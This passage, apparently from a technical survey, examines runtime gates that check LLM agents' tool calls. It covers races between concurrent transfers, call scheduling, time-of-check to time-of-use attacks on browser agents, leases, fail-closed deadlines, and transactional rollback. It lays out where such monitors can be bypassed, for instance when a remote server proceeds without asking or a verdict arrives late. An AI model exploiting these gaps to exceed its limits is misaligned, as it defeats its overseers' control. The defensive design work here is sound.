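The gate could also avoid the race by waiting for transfer A to finish before it checks B. It would then compare B with a completed total of 60 and refuse it. This restores Ferrando's condition, but calls take longer. Two permitted transfers of 30 seconds each would take a minute instead of 30 seconds, and one unanswered call could hold up all the others.

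The software can limit the delay by running unrelated calls in parallel and queuing only conflicting ones. Agentao, the runtime of Jin and colleagues, lets different tools run at the same time but runs calls to the same tool instance one after another. Jin and colleagues introduced this rule to protect data shared between calls to one tool, and it doesn't enforce a spending limit. Agentao decides whether to permit each call in a response before it runs any of them, so it could permit both transfers and then carry them out in sequence, spending 120. To prevent this, the gate has to check each call when it reaches the front of the queue.

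Queuing by tool can also group the wrong calls together. A tool for transfers and a tool for paying invoices may draw on the same account, but Agentao could run them in parallel. Two transfers from different accounts would wait for each other unnecessarily. AsyncFC lets developers state which resources a function reads and writes:

```
transfer(account)       reads and writes   account
pay_invoice(account)    reads and writes   account
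get_weather(city)       reads              weather/city
```

The scheduler delays a call if it conflicts with an earlier call or needs that call's result. It treats a function without a label as conflicting with all others, so a missing label only slows execution. An incorrect label is more dangerous because it may let two conflicting calls overlap.

The same scheduler can handle an agent that starts a checkpoint and requests a remediation before the checkpoint returns a result. If both functions declare that they write to the same server, the remediation waits for the checkpoint. If the checkpoint fails, AsyncFC cancels the remediation and sends the model the reason. Calls that don't depend on the checkpoint continue. AsyncFC doesn't check whether anyone has approved the remediation, so a gate still must.

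### When the world changes after the check

Even a single call can go wrong if somebody else changes what the gate has checked. For example, an agent may inspect a configuration file and find it safe, but an attacker may replace the file before the agent installs it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Reserving money or queuing the agent's own calls doesn't help, because the change comes from outside.

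*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of language-model agents acting on state that has changed since it was checked. It used 66 realistic tasks to test three defenses: rewriting the prompt, monitoring whether the checked state had changed, and fusing tools so that the check and the use happen together. Combined, they reduced the share of executed runs with this weakness from 12% to 8%. A review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found only one other study dedicated to the problem. That study found the weakness in ten open-source browser agents and showed that attackers could exploit it on many real websites, because a page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

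Repeating the check just before sending the call, as Zhang's runtime does, shortens the gap from perhaps minutes of reasoning to a fraction of a second, but adds an extra check to every call. The file can still change while the request is on its way. Only the service that holds the file can close this gap completely, by accepting a request such as "install this file if it is still version 7" and then checking the version and installing the file in a single step.

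A lease is another solution. The service stops anyone else from changing the file for, say, 30 seconds, so the check remains valid if the installation finishes in that time. Other users have to wait, and an installation that takes 40 seconds loses its protection before it ends. An agent also can't get a lease on a website whose owner doesn't offer one.

Zhang describes a temporary permission that allows one particular action once. The runtime reserves this permission before it sends the call, so two simultaneous deletions can't both use the same approval. If the outcome of the first deletion is unknown, the permission counts as used, and a person may have to approve the deletion again.

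### Verdicts that arrive after the release

Waiting for some checks would slow an agent down too much. If a second language model needs ten seconds to judge a report, a developer may have the report sent immediately and judged afterwards. A verdict of "violated" then comes too late to stop that report from being sent.

The gate can still prevent the violation by holding the report until a deadline and refusing it if no verdict has arrived. Failing closed this way also blocks some harmless calls. If each verdict independently has a 1% chance of missing the deadline, about 39% of sessions with 50 checked calls will have at least one call refused because its verdict was late. A longer deadline reduces these refusals but makes the agent wait more often.

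A late verdict must not change an earlier decision. Suppose the gate blocks a transfer at the deadline, and a "permit" verdict arrives five seconds later. By then, another transfer may have used the money. In AgenticRV, a late verdict can't change a decision that the software has already made. The agent has to request the transfer again, and the gate has to check it against the new total.

### Work that continues on another company's machines

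Once an agent has delegated a repair to another company's agent, the local gate can't hold the steps that follow, so the local software has to set limits beforehand. It can hand over a fixed amount of money, as in Concordat, or access to one server for ten minutes. Such limits work only if the bank or the server enforces them, because the local gate doesn't see the remote agent's calls. Khan mentions payment services that refuse a request when an agent's wallet is empty. A wallet with 50 in it limits the loss to 50, but the remote agent may run out of money or time halfway through a legitimate repair.

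A cooperative server can give some control back to the monitor. An MCP task can pause and request input from the client, for example to confirm the deletion of 4,000 files. The local gate can check this request like any other and withhold the answer. This doesn't protect against a server that proceeds without requesting input.

### Holding effects back and undoing them

Some systems treat a whole task like a database transaction. In *Cordon* (2026), the software lets an agent make reversible changes locally but holds back external effects, such as payments and emails. It checks everything together at the end and releases those effects only if the whole task passes. For the two transfers, it would find the total of 120 before either payment went out. This approach has the same limitation as an edit automaton that waits, because an agent that needs a reply to an email can't continue while the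 software is holding that email back.

If an effect has already happened, the software can try to compensate for it. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) requires a task that fails its conditions to be rolled back or compensated. After the two transfers, the agent could ask for one of the payments back. A successful refund brings the total down to 60, but the agent still broke the rule never to spend more than 100. The refund can also fail, such as when the recipient has withdrawn the money. The refund request is itself a tool call that may need approval and may time out.

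*Atomix* (2026) combines compensation with control over when effects become final. In a test with many deliberately injected faults, agents using it completed 57% of tasks cleanly, while all but one type of alternative completed between 0% and 7%. This suggests that careful handling of unfinished effects can make a large difference, although 43% of tasks still didn't end cleanly.

Atomix also acknowledges that compensation can't prevent an irreversible send. Once a secret has been emailed, a second email asking the recipient to delete it doesn't make it secret again. Data deleted without a backup can't be restored either. For such actions, only safeguards that work before release are useful, such as reservations, queues, leases, repeated checks and deadlines that fail closed. If a service can't support the safeguard an action needs, the gate has to refuse the action or leave it to a person.
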